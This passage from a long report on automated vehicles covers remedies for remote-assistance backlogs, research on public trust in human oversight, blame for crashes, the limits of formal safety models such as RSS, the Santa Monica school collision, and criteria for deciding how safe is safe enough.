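| Fewer requests | 2.8 per car per hour instead of 6 | Cars make more unusual decisions without a human check |
| Faster answers | 14 seconds each instead of 30 | Agents are likely to make more mistakes |
| More staff | 150 agents instead of 70 | About 100 have nothing to do on an ordinary day |
| Smaller fleet | 1,400 cars instead of 3,000 | Fewer rides |
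| Safer default behaviour | None; cars wait somewhere harmless | Slower trips, and cars need somewhere to pull over |

Reducing requests is the cheapest remedy, and Waymo chose it for dark traffic lights. It works well if most of the confirmations were unnecessary, which the 7,000 crossings suggest but do not prove. Vehicles must also handle junctions controlled by police, who took over some during the blackout. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis partly because of how they handled manually controlled intersections, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

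Extra staff would help with most surges, and a company could limit the cost by keeping trained people on call. But they would need to start within minutes, since most of the backlog in the example builds up in the first half hour. They also could not help if the power cut took down the mobile network, a possibility Smith raises.

Safer default behaviour is the only remedy in the table that still works when nobody can answer a car's request for help. A car that pulled over before asking could wait for an hour without blocking an ambulance. Smith says a system that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as Level 3, not Level 4. But pulling over is hard on narrow or crowded streets, and impossible for a car boxed in by other stopped cars.

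A limit on fleet size is the bluntest remedy, since it also reduces the number of rides available on days when nothing goes wrong. Beijing suspended some expansion of automated fleets a few weeks after the Wuhan stoppage, according to Gioino (2026). In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, propose a more flexible approach. Companies would need further permits as their fleets grew, and would have to show that they could handle large-scale failures. One way to show this would be a drill in which every car in a city requests assistance within the same few minutes.

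## Does human oversight earn trust, and is the trust deserved?

Supporters of human oversight expect it to rescue stuck cars and to make people more willing to ride in automated vehicles and share the road with them. The second expectation combines three claims: that an overseer reassures people, makes the vehicle safer, and gives the public someone who can answer for harm.

Human oversight may reassure passengers, prevent crashes or make someone accountable, and it can do any one of these without the others. A steward who dozes off in a shuttle may go on reassuring passengers who haven't noticed, but won't prevent a crash. A remote assistant may correct a car's mistake without passengers knowing. An operator may answer in court for a crash they had little chance of preventing. *Integrating Human-Centred Design Approach Into the Safety Assurance of CCAM Systems* (Hentati and Moldovan, 2026)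 separates objective safety, which crash statistics measure, from perceived safety, which is how secure people feel.

### Trust that matches the system

According to *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*, researchers commonly define trust in automation as people's willingness to rely on a system despite uncertainty and vulnerability because they expect it to serve their goals. In their review *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See called trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much rely on it beyond its abilities, and those who trust it too little reject help it could give.

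Suppose a Level 2 car has kept its lane perfectly for a month, and its owner starts reading messages on the motorway. The owner is trusting the car too much, because it may not recognise a stopped lorry. Now suppose the car slows to 20 km/h on a street that looks empty, and the driver impatiently accelerates. If the car had slowed for a school hidden behind trees, the driver trusted it too little.

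Distrust can also be justified. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes drivers who switched off Tesla's Autopilot or a test version of Full Self-Driving because passengers disliked how the car drove. One driver's wife had threatened divorce if the system was ever on again with her in the car. Having an attentive supervisor at the wheel had not reassured her, and she may have judged the system correctly, since the driver recalled three occasions when the car would have crashed without close supervision.

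Passengers in a supervised vehicle have to judge the overseer as well as the software. A robotaxi passenger who believes somebody is watching the whole trip trusts the oversight too much, even if they have a fair idea of how well the car drives.

### How failures, warnings and explanations change trust

Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how drivers' trust changes when an automated car fails in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*. They put 72 volunteers in a simulated Level 3 car and analysed the 50, aged 19 to 39, whose sessions ran properly. Each person made four runs of about five minutes behind another car, at 35 to 38 mph. Partway through every run, their own car began to follow too closely. In two runs, a message to brake appeared when the time to collision fell below 5 seconds, and in the other two the car gave no warning. After each run, participants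 rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 4.96 | 4.35 |
| No warning | 3.89 | 3.89 |

The car made the same mistake each time, but participants trusted it more when it alerted them. That is reasonable, since a car that detects its own problem gives the driver a better chance to act.

Trust in automated driving in general fell over the session. The share of participants who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% to 28%, and the share who agreed that such a system is safer than manual driving fell from 58% to 24%. Nobody made four runs without a failure, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop the failures caused. Some drop was appropriate after a car had tailgated four times in one session. But participants also became less willing to let a car drive in bad weather, which the runs did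 not test.

*Information vs situation* (2025) cites a virtual-reality experiment in which most people regained trust within a reasonable time after a self-driving car behaved faultily. This recovery is welcome if engineers have fixed the fault, but dangerous otherwise. *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, a review, cites a study of drivers taking over from automation that linked too much trust to worse performance.

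*Information vs situation* also reports a new online experiment on explanations, in which 206 licensed drivers looked at pictures of two trips. On the motorway trip, another car cut in dangerously, and on the suburban trip, the automated car slowed for a school that the driver could not yet see. Half the participants saw a display with only navigation and speed, and the other half also saw what the car had detected and what it planned to do.

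The fuller display raised trust slightly in both surprising moments. When the other car cut in, random pairings of one person from each group would show the better-informed person reporting higher trust about 20 percentage points more often than lower trust. The fuller display had almost no effect on how much of the driving people would leave to the car, except in one of the six scenes, the unexplained slowing in the suburb, where people with the basic display chose to take back more control. The explanation seems to have prevented under-trust in that scene, although choosing an answer beneath a picture is much easier than deciding in a moving car.

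The explanations that help people drive most safely may not be the ones they like best. *Information vs situation* cites an earlier simulator study in which a car with automatic braking gave spoken messages about its actions. Drivers preferred messages that gave only the reason, such as an obstacle ahead. They drove most safely when the messages gave both the action and the reason, but these messages also increased their negative feelings.

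### Does a person in charge reassure people?

Few studies have tested this directly. The largest, *Comfort with varying levels of human supervision in self-driving cars* (Kaszas and Roberts, 2023), analysed a European Commission survey of 27,565 people across the European Union. In September 2019, interviewers asked people at home how comfortable they would feel travelling in a fully automated vehicle under three kinds of supervision.

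| Supervision | Totally comfortable | Fairly comfortable | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human operator in the vehicle | 33.5% | 36.2% | 69.7% |
| A remote human operator | 10.4% | 26.2% | 36.6% |
| None | 6.6% | 15.2% | 21.8% |

An operator in the vehicle therefore raised the share of people who were comfortable by 48 percentage points, while a remote operator raised it by only 15. The type of supervision mattered more to women than to men. Men's odds of giving a higher comfort rating were 12% higher than women's with an operator in the vehicle, and 73% higher with no supervision. People who had recently heard about automated vehicles were more comfortable with supervised ones, but not with unsupervised ones.

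Some people preferred less supervision, and a disproportionate number of them were in Romania, Hungary and Poland. Kaszas and Roberts suggest that people in some of these countries may trust one another less. If that explains the preference, human oversight reassures people only when they trust the overseer.

These answers are predictions about an unfamiliar experience. Each person also rated all three arrangements, which may have led them to exaggerate the differences. The question about a remote operator described supervision, which suggests continuous watching, but Waymo's assistants do not monitor its cars between requests. A passenger who knew this might be less comfortable than the middle row implies.

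*A priori acceptance of automated rideshare services* (Pan, Stephens and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 580 people online about automated taxis with a safety operator on board or working remotely. People who trusted safety operators more saw less risk in the service, and those who saw less risk were more willing to use it. For taxis with an operator on board, willingness depended strongly on how easy the service seemed to use. For those with a remote operator, other people's opinions mattered more, as did supporting conditions such as roads and communications. These are correlations between stated attitudes and stated intentions, so they don't show that adding an operator would bring in passengers.

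Luger-Bazinger, Zankl and colleagues (2021), in *Factors Influencing and Contributing to Perceived Safety of Passengers*, had 16 people ride a shuttle on a closed track near Salzburg, Austria, with no steward on board. On one ride, the shuttle stopped without warning for about six minutes. After every ride, all the passengers said they had felt safe or very safe. When asked what would make them feel safer, they made 45 suggestions, almost half of which concerned contact with a control room. All 16 passengers wanted to be able to reach the control room after an unexpected stop, but only five wanted to contact it for information about the route.

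The passengers knew throughout that a control room was supervising the rides and that they had an emergency button, so the study had no unsupervised ride for comparison. They had also volunteered, and the 150-metre track had no other traffic.

In *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2020), 119 people rode a shuttle in ordinary Berlin traffic while a steward stayed out of sight. Passengers pressed the emergency button on 28 of the 62 rides to see what it would do. They linked pressing it to how safe they felt, so a working override may reassure people partly because they can test it, which they can't do in the same way with a remote assistant's judgement.

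*Rider trust and the role of the operator in automated shuttles* (Carriero, Crabtree and colleagues, 2020) surveyed riders of a University of Utah shuttle that had an operator on board. Those who had ridden more often reported slightly better experiences, but people who disliked their first ride were probably less likely to come back. None of these shuttle studies varied the overseer while keeping the ride the same and then recorded who chose to ride again.

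There is even less evidence about people outside the vehicle. Passengers in Nordhoff and colleagues' study expected to be more cautious about crossing in front of an automated shuttle, partly because they couldn't make eye contact with a driver, which a remote assistant would not solve. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports that researchers have studied pedestrians' responses to automated vehicles much more than drivers' responses. Most of the work on drivers uses simulators, and the "automated" car usually follows a fixed program. Such experiments can show how people respond to a car's movements, but not whether knowing about a human overseer makes them more willing to share the road with it.

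### Riders and everyone else

In recent surveys, most people are wary of driverless cars, but those who have ridden in one are much less so. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 American adults, of whom 71% were not too comfortable or not at all comfortable with travelling in a driverless car. Among the few who had ridden in one, 40% were extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not.

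In an October survey by Cox Automotive, 83% of riders said their opinion of automated vehicles improved after a ride, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). Of those who had never ridden in a robotaxi, 61% were uncomfortable without a human driver. Many also wanted the vehicles to be much safer than human drivers.

The two surveys differ on how many Americans have used a robotaxi. Cox found that 18% had, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, over three times Pew's figure. Growth between the surveys can't plausibly explain the gap. An extra 13% of American adults would be about 35 million people, while 400,000 Waymo rides a week would add up to about 14 million rides in that time, many of them by repeat customers. The surveys must have reached different kinds of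 people, or some respondents understood the question differently.

Pew's comparison doesn't prove that riding builds trust, because people who are afraid of robotaxis tend not to book them. Cox's question about whether opinions had changed is more direct, but it relies on memory. Living near robotaxis may also raise trust. In 2024, JD Power, a market research company, found 34% confidence among non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20% among non-riders nationally, though those cities may differ from the rest of the country in other ways.

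These riders had no driver or steward in the car, so evidently many people can become comfortable without a visible overseer. Their comfort is weak evidence of safety, however. If a robotaxi has a serious crash every million miles on average, a five-mile ride has a 1 in 200,000 chance of one. In a car ten times as dangerous, the chance would be 1 in 20,000, and nearly every passenger would still have a smooth trip.

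Riders are also too few to change national opinion much. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) surveyed 2,898 American vehicle owners in April and put its confidence index at 39 out of 100. The index was the same in 2024, although the share of owners who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58% over that time. Trust was lower when the stakes were higher, with 54% having high trust in a self-driving vehicle to collect food but only 31% to transport children. Only 16% were comfortable sharing the road with self-driving articulated lorries.

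A 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, had less encouraging results. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 13% of drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, up from 9% a year earlier, and that six in ten were afraid to ride in one. Kelley Blue Book adds that trust was at 15% in 2022 and that 53% would not choose a robotaxi.

AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers who knew something about automation increasingly preferred and trusted Level 2 systems, which keep a driver, while comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars fell. Comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose, so the decline does not reflect a general dislike of driverless transport.

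Opinion of self-driving cars varies widely between countries. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports that only 20% of Britons would be comfortable riding in a driverless car, compared with 31% of Americans, 39% of Poles and 43% of Singaporeans. More than 60% of Britons expected driverless vehicles to harm employment, and remote human oversight would do little to reassure taxi drivers about their jobs.

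### Reassurance without protection

The help passengers most want after an unexpected stop is contact with a control room, but that contact can fail when they need it. When Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, one passenger was stranded on a ring road and his calls kept disconnecting. Even a good connection reassures passengers more than it protects them from a crash, because a remote assistant usually can't react in time to prevent one.

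The public's growing trust in Level 2 systems may be deserved if the systems have improved. But the presence of a driver reassures people, and the systems give that driver reasons to stop watching.

### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its maker, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

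The Tempe crash only partly fits this description. The operator was convicted and Uber faced no criminal charge, but she could probably have prevented the death, and investigators also publicly criticised Uber.

The wrong answer about the Austin school bus could follow the same pattern. People could easily blame the agent, even though Waymo had designed a car that would abandon a correct decision because of one answer to an ambiguous question. If Waymo only retrained the agent, the next one could make the same mistake.

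One reply to Elish is that clear roles and disclosure can prevent blame from falling unfairly on the operator. In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Yoshida and Koopman want companies to state who makes safety-critical decisions, when and how. After an incident, they want the company to explain the cause, list what it is changing and publish a running record of whether the problem is improving. They argue that companies lose trust by playing down the human role, because the public learns of it anyway when police have to move stuck cars. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who works with JD Power on its survey, also calls for transparent performance data and clear accountability.

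Many people seem to want companies, not just individual operators, to be held responsible for failures. In a poll in Austin, Dallas and Houston, 80–83% of respondents supported making companies report every collision, and 72–79% supported mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Poll*. SAVE-US, a group that campaigns on the safety of these vehicles, ran the poll, so its choice of questions may have favoured stricter rules.

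But clear roles are not enough. A Level 2 driver's role is already clear, which makes it easy to blame the driver for failing at a task that people do badly. Level 3 protects the driver better, because the manufacturer is liable while the system is active, but BMW is dropping Level 3 for Level 2+. Yoshida and Koopman therefore add that companies must design the human's job around the limits of human attention and reaction time. In Austin, a precise job description would not have made the question about the bus clearer.

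Disclosure has a mixed record in these cases. In its public recall filing on school buses, Waymo gave a cause and a date for the fix, so outsiders could tell that its cars were still passing buses after that date. This probably reduced trust in Waymo, but for a good reason. In Tempe, publishing the rules for operators would not have stopped them from using their phones, but publishing how many operators Uber had caught breaking the rules might have led the state or the public to demand a second person in the car. As long as companies refuse to say how often remote staff step in, passengers have little basis for judging how much their safety depends on those staff.

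Yoshida and Koopman expect transparency to build trust, and cite JD Power's survey as evidence that the public's confidence gap is growing. But the survey's index is flat, and the survey did not test whether disclosure would raise confidence. In the experiments, fuller explanations raised trust a little, but it dropped steeply after people experienced repeated failures. Honest disclosure could therefore make some people less willing to ride. A passenger who learns that nobody watches the car between requests may feel less safe, but will understand more accurately what the remote centre can do.

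## Why is absolute safety out of reach in mixed traffic?

An honest robotaxi company would also have to tell passengers that neither its software nor its remote staff can prevent every crash. Better software would reduce crashes but could not eliminate them, because the car shares the road with people who make their own decisions and needs time and distance to stop.

### From a busy motorway to a parked car

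Other road users can cause a crash that a vehicle cannot avoid. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) describe a car surrounded by other vehicles on a motorway. If one of them swerves into it, the car has nowhere to go. The researchers write that forbidding cars from getting into that position would amount to "staying in the parking lot", because driving on any highway with more than two lanes leads to it.

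Cameras and laser scanners also need a clear line of sight, so they cannot detect a child behind a parked van until she steps out. Another vehicle with a view of the child could in principle transmit her position, but most vehicles in mixed traffic cannot do this.

Once the child is visible, the car still needs room to brake. Suppose it responds 0.3 seconds after she appears and then brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared. The table gives the highest speed from which it can stop before reaching her.

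| How far ahead the child appears | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 10 metres | 22.2 mph |
| 3 metres | 10.5 mph |
| 1 metre | 4.9 mph |
| 0.5 metres | 2.9 mph |

The closer to a car a hidden child might step out, the slower the car must be going to stop in time. A car that had to be certain of stopping for every child who might be hidden could not drive past a parked van at all. Even a stationary car would not be absolutely safe, because other drivers can run into it. Most of the incidents involving Uber's test cars before the Tempe crash happened because other drivers ran into them.

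This argument rules out a promise of zero crashes, but it doesn't show how many crashes are unavoidable, and it isn't an excuse for any particular one. Even a company with a terrible safety record could truthfully say that no car is perfectly safe.

### Never causing a crash

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a more modest aim, which is that an automated car should never cause a crash, although it may still be in one. Their model is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It starts from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when they might harm others, and turns it into rules that software can check. Five pieces of common sense underlie the rules:

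- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on your right of way. If another car is stuck in the junction when your light turns green, brake for it.
- Be careful where you cannot see far.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

The first rule depends on a safe following distance. RSS works this out for a bad case in which the car in front suddenly brakes hard while the car behind is still speeding up:

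d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

- *d* is the smallest safe gap between the two cars. If the formula gives a negative number, *d* is zero.
- *v* is the speed of the car behind, and *u* is the speed of the car in front.
- *ρ* (rho) is the response time of the car behind.
- *a* is the most that the car behind may accelerate during that time.
- *b* is the least braking that the car behind will then apply.
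- *B* is the most braking that the car in front is assumed to apply.

The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers while responding. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 metres per second squared, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8. Then *d* = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres, which is a gap of about two seconds at that speed. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

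| Assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| Values as above | 40.4 metres |
| The car behind takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 metres |
| The car behind brakes at 6 or more | 22.0 metres |
| The car in front brakes at 6 or less | 32.0 metres |
| The car in front could stop dead | 65.4 metres |

The same two cars at the same speed can therefore need a gap of either 22 or 65 metres. The last row is the most cautious, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it because traffic could not flow normally if every driver treated the car ahead as a stationary object. They want regulators to set the values because these determine how much bad driving by others a car must be ready for.

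If anyone exceeds those values, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the car in front brakes at 10 instead of 8. A car 40.4 metres behind that did only the minimum, speeding up for half a second and then braking at 4, would hit it at about 14 mph. If the following car instead held its speed for half a second and then braked at 8, it would stop with about 25 metres to spare. The formula doesn't include the extra margin a car has when it can brake harder than its assumed minimum.

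### What the proofs assume

The proof for a single lane is short. A car sets off only when the gap ahead is safe. If the gap later becomes unsafe, the car must respond within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula ensures that it can always do this without a collision. Each unsafe period therefore ends without a crash, and the next one starts from a safe gap.

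Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this reasoning to several lanes, junctions and pedestrians. A car works out its limits for each nearby road user separately and obeys the strictest. They prove that there are no crashes if everybody follows the rules, a result they call "utopia". The proof doesn't rule out crashes in mixed traffic, because people look at their phones, misjudge gaps and run across roads.

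Later researchers have made the mathematics more rigorous, but the result still depends on assumptions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of RSS built with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, and a method for converting the proved model into Python code that keeps the guarantee. The proof covers only movement along the lane, so it doesn't apply to a car that swerves in from the side.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates the rules in a logic of obligations and permissions. Under RSS, a driver may be assertive but not aggressive, and the paper treats that distinction as social because it depends on what a particular society accepts. The distinction can't be derived mathematically. If drivers in some city routinely cut in more sharply than the chosen parameter values allow, cars there can still crash even though the proof is valid.

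A safety guarantee can also cover much less than its headline suggests. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Naumann, Lauer and Stiller, 2018) describes its planning method as provably safe in all situations. The method assumes that other drivers will cooperate, for instance over who goes first where a road narrows, and checks whether they do. A second planner runs in parallel so that the car does not cause a collision if they fail to cooperate. But Naumann and colleagues acknowledge that no car can ensure absolute safety through its own behaviour. They describe the achievable guarantee as not causing a collision within the next one or two seconds.

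RSS can be compared with a method by Althoff and colleagues that calculates every area another road user could reach, except by behaviour that would make that person solely responsible for a crash. The exception keeps the car from being too cautious to move, but it also means the guarantee doesn't cover drunk or reckless drivers, who are among the people a passenger most needs protection from. RSS does require a car to avoid such a driver if it safely can, but there may not be room.

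Some crashes under RSS have no clearly responsible party. Suppose a car follows another at the distance RSS requires, and the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The following car may then hit that vehicle. The driver who swerved broke the rules by getting too close to the stationary vehicle, but wasn't in the collision. "Never causing a crash" therefore means never breaking the rules of RSS, and a car that follows those rules can still crash and injure its passengers.

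The rules also work only if the car correctly detects what is around it. For sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one death per billion hours of driving rather than zero. The rounded figure for human drivers is one per million hours.

*CoSafe* (2026) describes a safety layer that monitors a scene containing several automated vehicles and overrides their driving systems with coordinated paths only when those systems are unsafe. On a benchmark for mixed traffic, adding it to seven driving systems cut safety violations by an average of 87.8%, which still left about one in eight.

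### Santa Monica, January 23, 2026

Under a specific RSS rule, an automated car may assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not run out. Without some such assumption, it could hardly drive down a street lined with parked cars. But the assumed speeds of hidden people can vary by place, so a regulator could require cars to expect running children outside a school. The Santa Monica collision shows why that choice matters.

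*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2026) describes a Waymo car that dropped off a passenger in front of a Santa Monica elementary school at about 8:30 a.m. The report is preliminary and based partly on video from the car and a school camera. After the drop-off, the empty car turned left into 24th Street and headed north in daylight on a dry road. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane.

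A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth vehicle by its right rear door, walked round the front of it and hurried into the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. Her injuries were minor, and she did not need to go to hospital.

The girl came from the car's left and, given the position of the impact, had crossed most of the car's width when it hit her. If the car had reached the same point a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her.

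Waymo said its system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The company said the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*). An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick response made the impact much less severe.

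No remote assistant could have helped. At firm braking, a car takes about 0.7 seconds to slow from 17 mph to 6.

### Would a careful driver have been going slower?

Waymo's comparison puts the human driver in the same situation, presumably at the same speed. The obvious objection is that a careful driver would have gone more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating this question, and its opening document mentions the other children and the crossing guard nearby. The car had just stopped in front of the school to let somebody out, which gave its software good evidence that children were likely to be nearby.

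The NTSB found that the crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably exceeding the lower limit moments earlier. It may have been, but the car could also have left the slower zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph before braking by accelerating gently, at about 1 metre per second squared.

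Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much speed mattered. If the car and a human driver both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the company's comparison implies that the human starts braking about 0.3 seconds later. The table applies those two response times to other speeds, assuming that the girl appears at the same distance and stays in the way.

| Speed before braking | Impact with the car's response | Impact with the human's response |
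|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | None | 11 mph |
| 10 mph | None | None |

On these figures, the car would have stopped in time if it had kept to the 15 mph limit for a little longer. The human driver, who reacts more slowly, would have had to drive at about 12 mph. Driving 100 metres at 12 mph instead of 17 takes five to six seconds longer. The speeds are rounded and real brakes take a moment to build up force, so a difference of 1 or 2 mph is weak evidence. The objection is still strong, because an attentive driver at 12 mph would have done better than Waymo's car did at 17, even with a slower response.

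The top row supports Waymo. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes Riggs, a University of San Francisco academic, who said that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. How well the car did therefore depends on whether we compare it with the drivers who actually use 24th Street or with a careful driver.

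The investigations have not settled this. The NTSB's preliminary report of March 3 gives no probable cause. NHTSA asked Waymo how it maps school zones and how its cars detect groups of children, but the spaces for the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. Reuters mentioned the NHTSA investigation on November 9, 2026, but reported no outcome.

Finding that the car should have been going slower would not mean that absolute safety is possible, because even at 10 mph the car would have hit a child who stepped out 1 metre in front of it. But the finding would show that a crash that looks unavoidable in its last second can be one that was easy to avoid ten seconds earlier.

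### Vision Zero

Vision Zero, a policy that Sweden's parliament adopted in 1997, still aims for zero deaths and serious injuries, though not zero crashes. It applies to the whole road system, including streets, speed limits and the people who design them. Its defenders can accept that no vehicle can be guaranteed never to harm anyone. They argue that zero is still the right target for the system, because any other target means deciding in advance that some number of deaths is acceptable.

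By that measure, the Santa Monica collision was close to a success, because the child who ran in front of the car walked away. A standard of absolute safety would count it as a failure. Vision Zero also points to remedies other than software changes. The city could, for example, extend the 15 mph limit along the block or move the place where parents drop off their children.

Another way to reach zero is to make every driver keep a safe distance. *Vision Zero* (2019), a paper named after the Swedish policy, adapts RSS for cars with human drivers, using a system that brakes early to keep them out of dangerous situations. Its mathematical guarantee holds when everyone on the road complies with RSS. Under the Swedish policy, designers instead assume that people will make mistakes and try to ensure that those mistakes don't kill anyone. This assumption is more realistic on streets where children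 run to school.

Absolute safety, however, works badly as a condition for allowing a vehicle on the road. No vehicle could meet it, and a regulator who required it only of automated cars would leave the driving to people, who can't meet it either. A regulator can instead approve a vehicle with a stated level of remaining risk, judged for instance against a competent and careful human driver, and still investigate every death as a system fault that somebody must correct.

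## How safe is safe enough?

A regulator who accepts some remaining risk has to decide how much. Engineers and lawmakers have proposed at least six criteria for this. Several come from railways and heavy industry, where people debated acceptable risk for decades before self-driving cars existed.

### The six criteria

"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle from British workplace safety law, requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be out of proportion to the benefit. It sets no fixed limit for acceptable risk. Simon Burton, a safety director at Bosch, writes in the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020) that regulators often apply this principle to safety-critical systems. He concludes that a car slightly safer than the average driver may not be safe enough if good engineering practice could make it much safer.

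French railway engineers use the principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), "overall at least as good", which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Burton notes that people could dispute what an automated driving system replaces. If it is a fundamentally new technology and not a substitute for the driver, the comparison has no baseline.

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a German principle from railway safety, limits how much risk a new technical system may add. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children of about 5 to 15, which railway engineers put at 2 per 10,000 a year. A new system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. Human driving would fail this test in the United States, where about 40,000 people die on the roads each year, or roughly 12 per 100,000.

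Positive risk balance requires automation to cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. In 2017, a German government ethics commission made this a condition for licensing automated vehicles, and the German car industry has since treated it as its main guide, according to Koopman and Widen (2024) in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. Koopman and Widen (2024) also note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that Waymo and Cruise relied mainly on this criterion when they told the public that their cars were safe.

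ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions in electronic systems, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral concepts. ISO 21448 applies the same definition when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough, such as when a camera can't see far enough in fog. Koopman and Widen write that, in practice, companies list the hazards and reduce each one until it seems acceptable, and that neither standard explicitly requires them to add up the remaining risks. A third standard, UL 4600, covers the vehicle's total risk but leaves the company to define "acceptable" in its own safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. NHTSA also uses the concept of unreasonable risk, mostly by looking for a defect behind a pattern of incidents.

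The competent and careful human driver is the newest reference point. The UN rules of 2026 require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as this driver, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same words. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the British government's consultation on draft safety principles, explains that the average driver is a lower standard because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or skilled but careless. The law commissions that advised on the Act also considered two alternatives: a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and a vehicle that is safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to the commissions wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that.

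### One vehicle, six verdicts

Suppose that 1,000 people a year die on the roads of a country of 10 million, and 50 of them are cyclists. A new automated vehicle replaces every car. Total deaths fall to 500, but cyclist deaths double to 100, because the software often fails to predict when a cyclist is about to pull out. Deaths among everyone else fall from 950 to 400.

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
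|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Pass | Total deaths halve |
| GAMAB | Pass | The new system is safer overall than the old one |
| MEM | Fail | 5 deaths per 100,000 people a year, against a limit of 1 |
| ALARP | Depends on the cost of a fix | A cheap remedy for the cyclist problem would be compulsory |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Probable fail | The extra deaths share one identifiable cause |
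| Competent and careful driver | Fail around cyclists | Even average drivers kill half as many |

The MEM result shows the weakness of a fixed limit. Human drivers in this country cause 10 deaths per 100,000 people, so a regulator who applied the limit only to the new vehicle would reject the vehicle and keep human drivers, who are more dangerous.

Suppose better software and sensors would prevent the 50 extra cyclist deaths for $100 million a year, or $2 million per life. American transport officials value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so under ALARP, the company would have to pay for the fix. If the only fix cost $10 billion a year, the vehicle could pass without it.

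The last two verdicts depend on how one applies the words. An engineer who examines each hazard separately, as carmakers usually do, would find the cyclist hazard unreasonable, but one whose safety case considers only total risk might not. Similarly, a manufacturer could argue that its vehicle matches a careful driver overall, even though it does worse around cyclists. That argument would be difficult to make under Britain's draft principles, which call for vehicles to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

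A regulator can also approve a vehicle with restrictions. For example, it could allow the vehicle on motorways, where there are no cyclists, but keep it off city streets until the company fixes the software. These criteria conflict much less if the operational design domain can change.

### Turning a careful driver into a test

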